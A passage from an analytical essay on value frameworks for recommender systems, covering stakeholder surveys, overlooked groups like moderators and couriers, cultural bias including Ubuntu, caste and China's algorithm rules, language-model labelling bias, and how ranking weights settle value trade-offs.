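The method favoured values on which people agreed. For each value, the researchers subtracted the smaller of the "promotes" and "hinders" vote counts from the larger, and set a threshold of 5. A value with nine votes against three would pass, but one with nine against eight would not, although more people had chosen it. Power and conformity were among the values participants disputed, so the groups offer no clear support for adding either.

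The researchers say participants rarely chose wealth because most of them did not use social media professionally. Full-time video creators would probably have chosen it more often. All but four participants were between 18 and 35, which also limits what the results show about users in general.

Participants could write other values on blank cards, but none did, so the groups show which of the supplied values people connect with the buttons, but not what they would have named without prompting. A platform also can't conclude that users want more of a value in their feeds just because they think a button hinders it.

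### Experts and the public

Technology professionals compiled the 2022 list, so it matters whether their priorities resemble other people's. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed three groups in the US. After removing inattentive respondents, they had 516 people in a sample matched to the census, 607 crowdworkers (who do small paid tasks online) and 140 people who said they worked on AI.

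Respondents chose the five most important of 12 values, which the researchers had drawn mainly from published AI ethics guidelines. In the census sample, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When asked about particular systems, they also rated most values as less important than the public did.

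The public's four favourite values all have counterparts on the 2022 list, if usefulness counts as performance. The survey could not have revealed a missing value, because the researchers supplied all 12 values and did not explore what else people might have wanted. It could still reveal a difference in emphasis. For example, the public chose safety most often, but safety would get very little weight if every entry on the 2022 list were weighted equally.

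Respondents considered the values least important in the survey's scenario about a streaming service that recommends films. In the researchers' statistical model, the importance of fairness was 0.18 lower for the film service than for a bank that screens loan applicants, and 0.06 lower for practitioners than for the public. The corresponding differences were 0.18 and 0.10 for accountability, and both were 0.08 for privacy. The kind of system therefore mattered at least as much as who was answering. Respondents might have rated the values higher for a political news feed than they did for films.

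Other differences between the practitioners and the public explain part of the gap, but most of it remains unexplained. About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the census sample, and this accounted for about 27% of the difference over fairness. The smaller shares of women and Black respondents among practitioners accounted for about 15% of their lower ratings.

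The survey is only indirect evidence about the 2022 list. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the profession. Also, the largest identified group at the workshop for the 2022 list came from civil society. Jakesch and colleagues caution that a majority's preference does not show what developers should do.

No direct replication of the survey seems to have appeared. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) builds on it with interviews about agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The interviews explore why practitioners favour some values over others, but they don't include the public, so they can't test whether the difference found in the survey still holds.

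*Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 20 users and 10 practitioners about Chinese platforms that recommend local services such as restaurants and entertainment. The two groups approached fairness differently. Practitioners had also worked on privacy and trustworthiness, but users considered their efforts insufficient. KInIT reports a similar split in its workshops, where developers favoured values they could build into software, such as transparency and accuracy, while external stakeholders emphasised well-being and effects on society. KInIT gives no figures, so the size of these differences is unclear.

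Trustworthiness has no entry on the 2022 list, which is probably defensible. Jakesch and colleagues left trust out of their survey because it was too general and overlapped with transparency and accountability, and the newspaper staff in Bastian and colleagues' interviews couldn't agree on what it meant. The list includes things that might earn trust. But Chen and colleagues' study shows that a company can work on those things without convincing users, so it is still worth asking them whether they trust the result.

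### Creators, children, workers and non-users

Most entries in the 2022 appendix describe what a platform should do for its users. Creators are the best covered of the other groups. The entry on freedom of expression warns against unduly limiting the distribution of posts, and fairness can include how much exposure creators get. Stray and colleagues also point out that less popular artists need enough exposure to make staying on a platform worthwhile. The people behind those creators are easier to miss. Burke and colleagues call them upstream stakeholders and give the example of a songwriter, who may receive royalties when a service recommends someone else's performance of the song.

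Children appear in the appendix only through parental controls, an example design for safety. These controls cover what parents want to keep away from children, but not what children might want. Recommendations can also affect children who never see them. If a service suggests books to a teacher, the children who are given them are what Burke and colleagues call downstream stakeholders. The teacher may rate a book highly because it suits the lesson, and the service will have no record that it bored the class.

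The omission of moderators is more troubling, because several of the list's example designs, such as hate speech moderation, harassment reporting and appeals against content removal, create work for them. Stray and colleagues mention that labelling work may harm people's mental health, but their entry on mental health is about users. A platform could improve its safety figures by having moderators look at more disturbing material, and none of the example indicators would reflect the harm to them.

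The list also has no separate entry for delivery and other gig workers. Suppose a food service can recommend a restaurant one kilometre from the customer or a slightly better match six kilometres away. If the courier earns a flat fee for each delivery, the second restaurant means a much longer trip for the same money. A metric based on customers' satisfaction would still favour it.

Chen and colleagues studied platforms of this general type but did not interview couriers or the merchants whose businesses are ranked. They chose users and practitioners because every commercial recommender has both, which makes the findings easier to apply elsewhere. However, this choice excludes groups found in only one kind of service.

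Non-users are hard to consult because surveys in the app don't reach them. Stray and colleagues give the example of a recommender that sends many visitors to a previously obscure place. The visitors may all be delighted, but the residents have no way to respond. The data has the same bias. Burke and colleagues note that typical recommendation datasets contain little or no information about anyone except the people who receive recommendations.

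KInIT's procedure could help to find such groups. Its researchers sorted stakeholders by how strongly the system affects their values and how much influence they have over its design, then gave priority in the workshops to groups that are strongly affected but often underrepresented. Moderators and couriers would probably qualify. But participants ranked values from a prepared framework, so even if a courier had attended, the researchers might have learned only how much the courier cared about the listed values, and not that income was missing.

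### Labor and sustainability

Labor and environmental sustainability have entries, but they received little attention in the workshop and the literature. This may be because the paper by Stray and colleagues concentrates on social media, news and entertainment, and treats online shopping and recruitment as secondary. Labor is hard to ignore when recommending jobs, as is sustainability when recommending flights.

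According to the paper's introduction, shopping recommendations could shift behaviour on a large scale, with significant economic and environmental effects, which is a reason to take these values more seriously. KInIT's external stakeholders also emphasized societal impact. This suggests that such values may come up more readily when other people are asked, though KInIT does not report whether these stakeholders mentioned labor or the environment.

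The labor entry's definition covers meaningful work and the harm of job insecurity, which could apply to couriers and moderators as well as to anyone else. But its only example design is to show users jobs that they would want, and its indicator is a questionnaire about meaning in work. A company that followed the example could help its users find better jobs without considering the people who work for it. It could correct this without adding a new value by asking its own workers the same questions.

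The sustainability entry covers the environmental effects of both the software and what people buy. One example design is to report the energy that machine-learning models use. The other is to direct users towards climate-friendly options. The indicator, the carbon footprint of individual products, concerns what people buy.

These effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose a shop's recommender uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to serve a million visits, and generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Running the recommender then causes 400 kilograms of emissions. If the recommendations also lead to one purchase in every 1,000 visits of a product with a footprint 10 kilograms larger than the alternative, they add 10,000 kilograms, or 25 times as much. These figures are invented, but they show how a shop could halve its computing energy and barely change its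 total emissions.

For a music service, however, the energy used by the software matters more than the choice of songs, because playing one song instead of another makes almost no difference to emissions. Burke and colleagues suggest using more efficient models and recommending local artists whose concerts listeners can reach without a long journey.

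## Whether the lists reflect one culture

Most of these lists come from a small part of the world. The review of news research covered only papers in English, the newspaper interviews took place at a Dutch and a Swiss publisher, and the 2022 list came mainly from people in the United States. The lists may therefore describe what educated Westerners care about, even though they are presented as lists of human values.

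A list can reflect one culture by omitting values that matter elsewhere, by defining a value such as autonomy in a way that only some cultures would recognize, or by assuming which values take priority. A list may have one of these faults without the others, and the 2022 list does worst on definitions.

Stray and colleagues never claimed that their list was universal. They write that the importance of duty, tradition and other societal values varies considerably between cultures. But several of them worked for companies with users all over the world, so it still matters how well the list applies in different cultures.

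### Where the definitions come from

Nearly all the workshop's participants work in the US, and 18 of the journal version's 22 authors give an American affiliation. Of the other four, two work at the BBC and two at the University of Amsterdam. Affiliations show where people work, not where they grew up, so they are weak evidence about anyone's values, and the appendix is better evidence.

Many of its indicators come from Western surveys. The sense of belonging to a neighbourhood comes from the UK's Office for National Statistics, charitable donations from the American General Social Survey, and learning new things in life from the European Social Survey. The indicator for privacy is an impact assessment under the European Union's data protection law.

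Some definitions have a similar origin. In the entry on liberty, users should be able to "pursue their own good in their own way", which closely follows a sentence in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), though the entry doesn't credit him. One definition of diversity refers to informed citizens "in a democratic society". Voter turnout, an indicator of civic engagement, means little where elections offer no real choice and means something different where voting is compulsory.

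The entries on rights are more international. Those on freedom of expression, progress, diversity and sustainability quote treaties and declarations from the United Nations or UNESCO, its cultural agency. Governments from every region helped to negotiate them, so the texts aren't the product of one culture, although a government's signature doesn't show what its citizens care about.

### What the authors added

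Stray and colleagues anticipated the American bias and also drew on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's global "techno-moral virtues", the feminist ethic of care, and African philosophical traditions that emphasize bonds between people.

Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) combines Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics into twelve virtues for life with modern technology. Justice, empathy, care and civility have clear counterparts on the 2022 list. Accuracy partly covers honesty, and screen-time limits partly cover self-control. Courage, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity, wisdom and humility have no entry. Humility is also among the values that the list omits from Schwartz's theory, which was one of its sources.

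The ethic of care developed in response to moral theories built around impartial rules, and including it helps correct that bias in the list. It came largely from American feminist work in psychology and philosophy, so it doesn't broaden the list geographically.

Two of the appendix's 31 rows name non-Western traditions. The row for care, compassion and empathy mentions Confucian and Buddhist traditions and Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition. The row for tradition and history mentions that rituals or conventional norms are among the five central virtues of Confucianism. Its example design is the promotion of cultural events, for which it cites a study of a vegetarian festival in Phuket, Thailand.

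The only source for Ubuntu is an article about corporate social responsibility in South Africa, from a journal of business governance. That is an odd choice of reference for a philosophical tradition.

In the row for care, the added sentence on Ubuntu, Confucianism and Buddhism affects only the first column. The indicator is the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire about an individual's traits that researchers introduced in a study of autistic adults. The example design is best practice in suicide prevention.

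The additions may have influenced the list more than the citations show. They could be the reason it has entries for care, duty or community, but nobody outside the group can tell without the authors' long list. They did not, however, change the definitions of autonomy, privacy or control, where a relational philosophy would make the most difference.

### A person through other people

The appendix sums up Ubuntu with the saying that a person is "a person through others". On this view, people become who they are through their relationships. Other people teach a child to speak, give an adult a role and hold both to standards. Asking what is good for someone therefore also means asking about the people around them.

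The 2022 entry on agency and autonomy starts from the individual. A platform should support intentional action and help users achieve their goals. One indicator, listed under control, is the statement "Other people usually control my life". Suppose a woman, her parents and her sisters decide together which job she should take. She might agree with the statement and score as having little control. A relational view could count the same decision as a normal use of her autonomy, provided her family also listens to her.

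Privacy would change too. According to the appendix, users should determine whether and how a platform collects their personal data. But when someone uploads their phone contacts so that a service can recommend friends, the data describes hundreds of other people, some of whom don't use the service. The uploader's consent is enough if the data belongs to the uploader, but if it belongs to a set of relationships, the others should have a say.

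A relational recommender might even need a different score. The usual formula adds up one user's predicted responses. An alternative would be

$$S = v + \lambda \sum_j b_j$$

where $v$ is the item's value to the user, $b_j$ is the benefit to another person $j$ if the user sees it, and $\lambda$ sets how much other people count. Say a comedy clip is worth 0.3 to a user and nothing to anyone else. A post from a lonely cousin is worth 0.1 to the user, but the cousin would gain 0.5 from a reply. With $\lambda = 0$ the clip ranks first. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the cousin's post scores 0.35 and overtakes it.

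This comes close to breaking the 2022 list's rule that a platform should not manipulate users for the benefit of other stakeholders. Showing someone a cousin's post is hardly manipulation, but repeatedly steering people towards their obligations might be. Whether such steering is a reminder or an intrusion depends partly on whether one sees the cousin as a separate stakeholder.

Relational views also have risks. A teenager who reads about a religion her parents reject needs privacy from her family, and a rule that made the family the owner of the data would expose her. Defenders of Ubuntu could answer that a family that punishes her for reading is failing in its part of the relationship. That is a good philosophical answer, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to set the default without knowing the family.

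### Fairness in India

The usual definitions of fairness may also not fit outside the West. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), argued that the subgroups, values and methods of fairness research are centred on the West. They drew on 36 interviews and an analysis of how algorithms are used in India, and found that data was often unreliable for social and economic reasons, that developers seemed to apply double standards, and that people aspired to AI without questioning it.

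A recommender's fairness metric can miss a large gap, depending on which subgroups it compares. For example, a video service might have equal numbers of men and women creators, half of each from dominant castes and half Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. If every dominant-caste creator gets 80 units of exposure and every Dalit creator gets 20, men and women both average 50. A gender fairness metric would show a gap of 0, even though the gap between castes is 60.

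The 2022 entry on fairness could accommodate this because it doesn't specify any groups, so the bias would come from a team's choice of metric rather than from the definition. But Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting a model to local groups can be superficial where its makers are far removed from the communities it harms. For example, a platform could add caste to its fairness metric without giving Dalit users any way to complain or to influence the system.

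### China's official list

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation are an official list from outside the West. They took effect on 1 March 2022, four months before the preprint of the 2022 list. The internet regulator issued them jointly with the authorities for industry, policing and markets. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) provide an English text in *Translation*. The table compares the provisions' main requirements with the 2022 list.

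| Demand on providers | Article | Nearest 2022 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold "mainstream value orientations" and present matching content prominently on front pages, in trending searches and in pop-ups | 6, 11 | None |
| Don't build models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption | 8 | Mental health |
| Don't distribute news from organisations outside a range set by the state | 13 | None; conflicts with freedom of expression |
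| Tell users about the system's basic principles, purposes and workings | 16 | Transparency |
| Let users switch recommendations off and delete the tags that describe them | 17 | Control; privacy |
| Offer versions suited to minors, and don't encourage them to imitate unsafe behaviour | 18 | Safety, through parental controls |
| Consider older people's needs, such as travel and medical care, and help protect them from fraud | 19 | Accessibility, in part |
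| Protect workers' pay, rest and holidays when software assigns their jobs | 20 | Labor, in part |
| Don't use customers' habits to treat them unreasonably differently on price | 21 | Fairness |

Much of this would be ordinary in EU regulation. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Some demands cover subjects missing from the 2022 list, which has no entry about couriers' pay and doesn't mention older people. But these gaps are weak evidence of a cultural difference, because Western couriers presumably care about their pay too. The provisions cover workers partly because Article 2 counts software that dispatches jobs as a kind of algorithmic recommendation.

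The main difference is the demand for mainstream values. According to The Star's *China’s Internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’* (2019), under an earlier Chinese draft regulation this meant directing users to approved material on subjects such as Xi Jinping Thought and the country's economic and social development. In IAPP's *China's draft algorithm regulations*, Helen Toner, one of the translators, said that such aspirational-sounding mandates would seem unusual to Western observers.

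Critics of the 2021 draft objected mainly to state control. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) approved of its controls on user profiles and its audit requirements, but called the duty to promote mainstream values a sign of a "paternalistic and authoritarian state". New America's *What We Can Learn From China's Proposed AI Regulations* welcomed the right to opt out but called government control over algorithm design "extremely problematic". VentureBeat's *What we can learn from China's proposed AI regulations* described the draft as the first government effort that could dictate which values recommenders optimize. The final text kept the duty to promote mainstream values, but Toner and colleagues note that it dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

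Article 14 of the final text forbids providers to manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires them to use the same lists to present mainstream values. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, describes information control as a central goal of the rules, alongside protections for workers and limits on price discrimination.

This makes the provisions poor evidence about what Chinese users value. They show what a government wants from platforms, and a government can present its own interests as its people's culture. They more clearly show that a list of values can serve very different purposes once someone has the power to enforce it. A duty to promote "tradition" or "constructive discourse" could be abused in much the same way.

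The provisions also influence what companies build. Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* that major platforms changed their systems after the internet regulator campaigned against "information bubbles", feeds that narrow what users see. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, added a feature for evaluating content preferences. Western researchers usually defend diversity on democratic grounds, but the Chinese regulator wants something similar without making that argument. People from different political traditions may therefore agree on a metric but disagree about its purpose.

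Chinese regulators have since returned to protecting minors and workers. A draft regulation from September 2026 would limit algorithms that induce minors to overuse a service, according to Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026). The regulator justified it partly by citing a global trend, as several countries already restrict social media for under-16s. Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026) reports that in October the labour ministry proposed 54 articles to protect couriers, drivers and livestreamers and to regulate platforms' algorithms. China and the West seem to be moving in the same direction on these subjects.

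### How far priorities differ

To get evidence about people rather than governments, researchers have to ask people. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each. Participants filled in standard value questionnaires, including Schwartz's. They also explained which values they would put first in specific situations, such as a family dispute, and how they would want an AI system to respond.

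The questionnaires predicted these situational priorities only weakly, and a person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Someone might put harmony before independence at work and do the opposite when choosing whom to marry. The communities also disagreed about which situations reveal their values. Even among countries with a shared Confucian history, one country's value profile was a poor substitute for another's. A profile from only some of a country's subgroups was also a poor substitute for a profile of the whole country.

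This is a problem for value-based feeds. In one of their experiments, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues set each user's feed weights from a general questionnaire. They cite research in which people's general priorities predict behaviour in many contexts, from cooperation to voting. Both results can be true, because a general priority may predict behaviour on average over many decisions but predict any single decision poorly. Ranking a feed involves thousands of small decisions, so the average might be good enough, but users could still feel misunderstood on the topics they care about most.

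People could also reach the same answer from different values. One person may advise a friend to attend a cousin's wedding because it is a family duty, and another because weddings are fun. If both click on a post about the wedding, the clicks don't distinguish duty from pleasure, and the platform may recommend more parties to someone who wanted to see more of their family.

The study probably overstates how much cultures differ in everyday life. Yao and colleagues chose situations for their cultural distinctiveness, and participants answered only questions they had rated as highly distinctive. Language models had first screened the questions, keeping only those where the models' answers differed between cultures, so the study may also have missed cultural differences that those answers didn't reflect. The questions concern conversations with AI systems, so it is unclear how well the findings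 apply to feeds.

### Language models as labellers

If the language model that labels posts by value reads them as an American would, a neutral list won't produce a neutral feed.

Suppose a woman posts that she has turned down a job abroad to look after her parents. Raters in country A give the post an average of 1 out of 6 for tradition, and raters in country B give it 4. A model that has learned from country A's ratings gives it 1. For a user in country B who wants only tradition, the post then ranks below a post about a local festival that everyone rates 3, although by local standards it should rank above it. The user chose the right value, and the list had a name for it, but the label was foreign. (All these ratings are invented.)

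Several findings suggest such a tilt is likely. Yao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models often showed Western or English-speaking biases. They attribute these biases to unbalanced training text. In their own tests, models that simulated members of the four Asian cultures gave less varied answers than real people and reflected some subgroups more than others. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to those of real people but did not remove the problem.

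A 2025 study by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, which Epstein and colleagues summarize, provides another hint. Language models rewrote constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic threads, and people judged which values the comments expressed. The rewritten versions expressed conservative values less and prosocial values, such as benevolence, more. Some of this shift may be desirable in a hostile thread, but conservative values are also in the half of Schwartz's circle that the 2022 list covers less well. If a platform combined the list with such a model, both could underrepresent those values.

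These studies examine what models write rather than how they label. The closest evidence on labelling concerns hate speech. Nayeon Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in the US, the UK, Australia, Singapore and South Africa to label the same English posts. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts, and language models tended to match the labels from the US, the UK and Australia better. Because the posts were all in English, differences between languages could well be larger.

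Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for Schwartz's values. Epstein and colleagues worked only with American raters and feeds. They also removed posts that a model judged hard to understand, which left about 63% of the public posts they had collected. This filtering was reasonable for a labelling task, but it may have removed slang and references that mean a lot within a small community.

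Their data does show that labels vary with the rater's background, even within one country. Republicans were more likely than other raters to see humility, pleasure and independent thinking in a post. Republicans and men also benefited more when the researchers adapted the model to individuals, which suggests that labels based on consensus had suited them less well. Since raters in one country differ by political party, raters in different countries, such as Nigeria and Norway, probably differ too.

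Personalization could help, but the researchers based the questions they asked each user on posts that had divided 51 earlier participants. People in another country might disagree about different posts, so a team would need to develop new questions there before adapting the model to anyone.

### What Schwartz's theory can rescue

The best reply to the charge of cultural bias is that human values have a common structure even where priorities differ. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe Schwartz's theory as extensively validated across populations. If his circle of values recurs across cultures, people in those cultures recognize the same basic motives and experience similar conflicts between them. Priorities may also differ less than one might expect. In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared samples from more than 50 countries and found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually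 ranked near the top and power near the bottom.

This is a serious argument against the idea that self-direction, say, is a Western invention. It also gives designers a standard that doesn't depend on who attended a workshop in the US. They can compare any list with the circle to see what is missing. The 2022 list, for example, covers order and status only thinly.

The evidence also has limits. Schwartz's original study surveyed students and teachers, who are more educated than most people. Researchers also gave everyone the same items, so a value could appear in the results only if the survey included it. A structure that recurs across countries shows that those items relate to one another in similar ways, but people may hold other values that the items leave out.

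The theory doesn't cover entries such as transparency and accountability, so their definitions need to be tested separately in each place. It also doesn't show how a value appears in a post. People in two countries may both value caring but disagree about whether moving an elderly parent to a nursing home is an example of it.

Ubuntu raises a more basic difficulty because it holds that a person exists through other people. In Epstein and colleagues' diagram of Schwartz's theory, the broadest division separates outcomes for oneself from outcomes for others, and someone who believes in ubuntu might reject that division. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, because Schwartz's is a finding about how people's answers correlate and ubuntu's is a claim about what a person is. Southern Africans' questionnaire answers could fit the same circle, and they could still object to a settings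 page that asks them to choose between their own success and caring for others.

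## Why a list does not settle priorities

The 2022 list gives a team 32 values to consider, but the team still has to decide which to prioritize when they conflict. Stray and colleagues leave that decision open. The first unsolved problem they list is the lack of any widely agreed process through which the people a recommender affects can help set priorities among values and resolve trade-offs.

### Conflicts between values

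The paper names the main conflicts between values. Free expression conflicts with safety, because if users can post whatever they like, others may feel threatened. Privacy conflicts with usefulness, because a platform that respects privacy wouldn't try to infer whether someone has a particular disease, even though an early warning might help them. A recommender that considers only the well-being of individuals may harm society. Entertaining content may satisfy people now, but informative content might do them more good later.

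Some of these conflicts are between one person's own values, so that person can settle them. A user can decide how much privacy to give up for better recommendations, and Stray and colleagues suggest giving people control over what a platform infers about them. Free expression and safety are harder to reconcile, because the person who posts and the person who feels threatened would each decide in their own favour. No single user can settle a conflict when the harm falls on society.

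A user who seems to have an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos is a difficult case because many entries on the list apply. Control and agency conflict here. Under liberty, a platform should not stop users from exploring certain types of information, and under privacy, it arguably shouldn't have inferred the illness. The entries on mental and physical health favour protecting the user. Counting the entries on each side doesn't resolve the conflict, because the list splits some values into more entries than others.

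Classification errors make the decision even harder. In an invented example, a million people ask for dieting videos and 2% of them have an eating disorder. A model detects 80% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so it flags 16,000 people who have an eating disorder and 49,000 who don't. If the platform withholds the videos from everyone flagged, it overrules about three people without an eating disorder for every one it might protect. A list of values doesn't help a team decide whether that is too many.

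A platform can avoid part of the conflict by limiting how much of this content anyone sees. Stray and colleagues describe a method that finds the users whose recommendations contain the largest share of unhealthy items and trains the recommender to reduce that share. The method improved results for the worst-affected users and on average. The platform doesn't have to diagnose anyone, and people can still watch some dieting videos. But someone has to decide which items are unhealthy and whether one video in five is too many.

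### What the weights decide

In a ranking score, the weights settle such conflicts, whether or not anyone thinks of them as value judgements. Here are two invented posts.

| | Engagement | Informativeness | Score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Post B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Post A ranks first with the first pair of weights and post B with the second. The order changes when the weight on engagement passes 0.625, so a team that chose 0.60 and a team that chose 0.65 would rank the posts differently, though both could say they had followed the list.

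The effect of equal weights depends on how the scores are spread, so equal weights are not neutral. Suppose the model that rates informativeness compresses all its ratings to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that A's rating becomes 0.44 and B's becomes 0.54. With equal weights, A now wins by 0.67 to 0.57, and the engineers have favoured engagement without changing the weights.

A team that tries to treat the whole 2022 list fairly has the same problem. It could weight every entry equally, or it could weight every theme equally and divide each theme's weight among its entries.

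| Theme | Entries | Share if entries count equally | Share if themes count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 11 | 34% | 17% |
| Legal and human rights | 7 | 22% | 17% |
| Public discourse | 5 | 16% | 17% |
| Societal values | 5 | 16% | 17% |
| Usefulness | 3 | 9% | 17% |
| Safety | 1 | 3% | 17% |

If every entry has equal weight, well-being gets about a third of the total and safety gets almost none. If every theme has equal weight instead, each well-being entry gets only about 1.5%, so safety counts 11 times as much as mental health.

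Whether entries or themes get equal weight can change what people see. Suppose a prank video scores 0.8 on every well-being entry and 0.1 on safety, a calmer video scores 0.6 and 0.9, and they are equal on everything else. If every entry has equal weight, the prank video gains 0.069 over the calmer one on well-being and loses 0.025 on safety, so it ranks first. If every theme has equal weight, it gains 0.033 and loses 0.133, so the calmer video ranks first.

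The themes were never meant as weights, but a team has to choose some initial weights, and both obvious choices include a decision about how much safety matters.

### Sums, minimums and sliders

A weighted sum lets a gain in one value make up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.7 on engagement and 0.3 on informativeness, an extra 0.1 of engagement offsets a loss of about 0.23 of informativeness. This is convenient for everyday trade-offs but alarming when enough predicted likes could outweigh a threat of violence.

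A minimum score prevents this. If a platform requires every post to score at least 0.5 on informativeness and then ranks by engagement, it drops A, however popular A is. If the platform instead requires a slate of ten posts to average at least 0.4, and there are plenty of posts like A and B, it can show six like A and four like B.

Minimum thresholds suit values that people regard as rights, but they work badly when there are many of them. If 80% of posts meet each threshold, and meeting one has no bearing on meeting another, about 107 posts in 1,000 meet ten thresholds, and on average fewer than one meets 32. More posts would pass in practice because the values overlap, but a team still couldn't protect every value on the list this way. It would have to choose which values get a threshold, and the list doesn't help with that choice.

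*Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski, 2022) describes one way to set priorities, called "value dams and flows". Designers survey stakeholders and try to remove dams, which are features that even a small group strongly opposes. Flows are features that a large share of people want. On a platform for sharing code, logs of people's searches were a dam and reports of how often people used each contribution were a flow, so the designers decided to record how often people used the code but not who had searched for it. Kozlovski objects that such surveys reveal what stakeholders prefer, which may differ from what designers ought to do.

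Platforms can also let users set the weights, so that someone who wants news can favour post B and someone who wants to relax can favour post A. But few people use recommender controls, so nearly everyone would still get the default weights. A user's settings also affect only what that user sees, so they can't settle how much exposure a new artist deserves or whether a threatening post should reach anyone.

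Software can search for good weights, but designers have to give it a goal. In work that Stray and colleagues describe, Smitha Milli and co-authors estimated the value of viewing, liking and sharing a tweet from how these actions related to users' rare clicks on "see less often". Someone first had to decide that this button was the most reliable sign of what users don't value. Other methods adjust the weights automatically to improve an overall result, but designers still have to define what counts as better, such as whether it is an improvement if people view more items but spend less time and report lower satisfaction.

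Another approach is to keep only the options that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other option is better on one value without being worse on another. This would eliminate a third post that scored 0.5 on both engagement and informativeness, because B is better on both, but it gives no way to choose between A and B.

### Values without a common scale

A weighted sum requires an exchange rate between values, and Kozlovski argues that some values have none. Justice, unlike height, has no unit of measurement. Two designs may then be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". Each is better in some respect, but neither is better overall, and they aren't equally good either, since it would seem wrong to choose between them by tossing a coin. Chang argues that the rational course is then to commit to one option, and that the commitment itself becomes a reason for choosing it.

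Kozlovski applies this to two designs for a news feed. One exposes users to opinions that differ from their own, which serves diversity. The other favours posts they are likely to agree with, which serves autonomy. The company could commit itself to one design, each user could choose, or, if the feed affects society at large, the public or its government could decide. Kozlovski's rule of thumb is that the people affected by the choice should make the commitment.

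This explains well why more data may not settle a conflict, but the rule of thumb is hard to apply to a large platform because its feed affects users and society at the same time. A ranking system also needs numerical weights, so a company that commits to diversity still has to decide whether to give it a weight of 0.3 or 0.5.

Another worry is that a company could declare any two designs to be on a par and choose the more profitable one. Kozlovski replies that commitments count only when the ordinary reasons don't settle the choice, so they can't justify a design that those reasons rule out. However, somebody has to judge whether the reasons settle it, and at a private company that will usually be the company itself. Philosophers also dispute whether parity exists.

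Other critics find problems in value-sensitive design, the method from which the 2022 list takes its definition of values. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that the method lacks an ethical theory. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, says one of its three most prominent problems is that it cannot justify trade-offs. Another is that designers let stakeholders' values guide the design without asking whether people ought to hold them. If a group of users considers it important to see their opponents humiliated, that counts as a value under the definition. Stray and colleagues left it off their list, but the definition did not require this.

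An ethical theory might help less than these critics hope. Utilitarianism could rank every option by the happiness it produces, but platforms don't have the measurements of well-being this would require. If a theory has several basic values, those values can conflict. Kozlovski gives the example of a framework for designing care robots, based on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. The framework has no rule for what to do when two of these conflict.

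### Who sets priorities in practice

Inside companies, which values take priority often depends on who has to approve a change. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that changing the news feed to improve well-being would probably reduce the time people spent there. Later decisions suggest that the company would accept only limited losses of this kind. In late 2020, employees found that users considered many of the most viral posts "bad for the world". They built a classifier to move such posts down the feed, but executives shelved it because people opened Facebook less often. According to an internal post that reached *The New York Times*, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

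In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large set of internal documents that describe several cases in which Zuckerberg and other executives overruled the civic integrity team. One document, about a proposal to protect public discourse, states that the company "wouldn't launch if there was a material trade-off with MSI".

MSI stands for meaningful social interactions, the metric Facebook had adopted as its proxy for well-being. It had since become a main target for most teams. A proposal that served another value could fail because it lowered MSI, so in effect the company's minimum threshold protected engagement.

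A company may also prioritize a value mainly because doing so looks good. Instagram tested whether hiding the number of likes would improve teenagers' experience and found that it didn't, but released the feature anyway. According to a leaked discussion, executives had expected the press and parents to see it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users.

These cases are not a representative sample, because Haugen chose which documents to copy and journalists chose which to report. There may have been other decisions in which well-being took priority without a dispute. But these cases do show that a company can have a well-being or civic integrity team without giving those values priority.

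Priorities can also shift without anyone overruling a colleague. For *Balancing Needs and Values* (2026), van Es and Nguyen held workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and technical staff at a leading Dutch online news platform that was developing value-driven recommendations. Technical aspects that suited immediate business goals tended to come first. Van Es and Nguyen attribute this to practical reasons rather than ill intent or unwillingness to consider other values. Some staff also had misconceptions about recommenders, which probably made it harder for them to argue for a value in terms the engineers could use. The study covers only staff at one organisation, so it can't show what readers would have put first.

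### When users curate the feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) asked young Americans to do the ranking themselves. In an initial survey, participants had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers interviewed 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, who had reacted to low-quality news but gave that type of content at most one coin.

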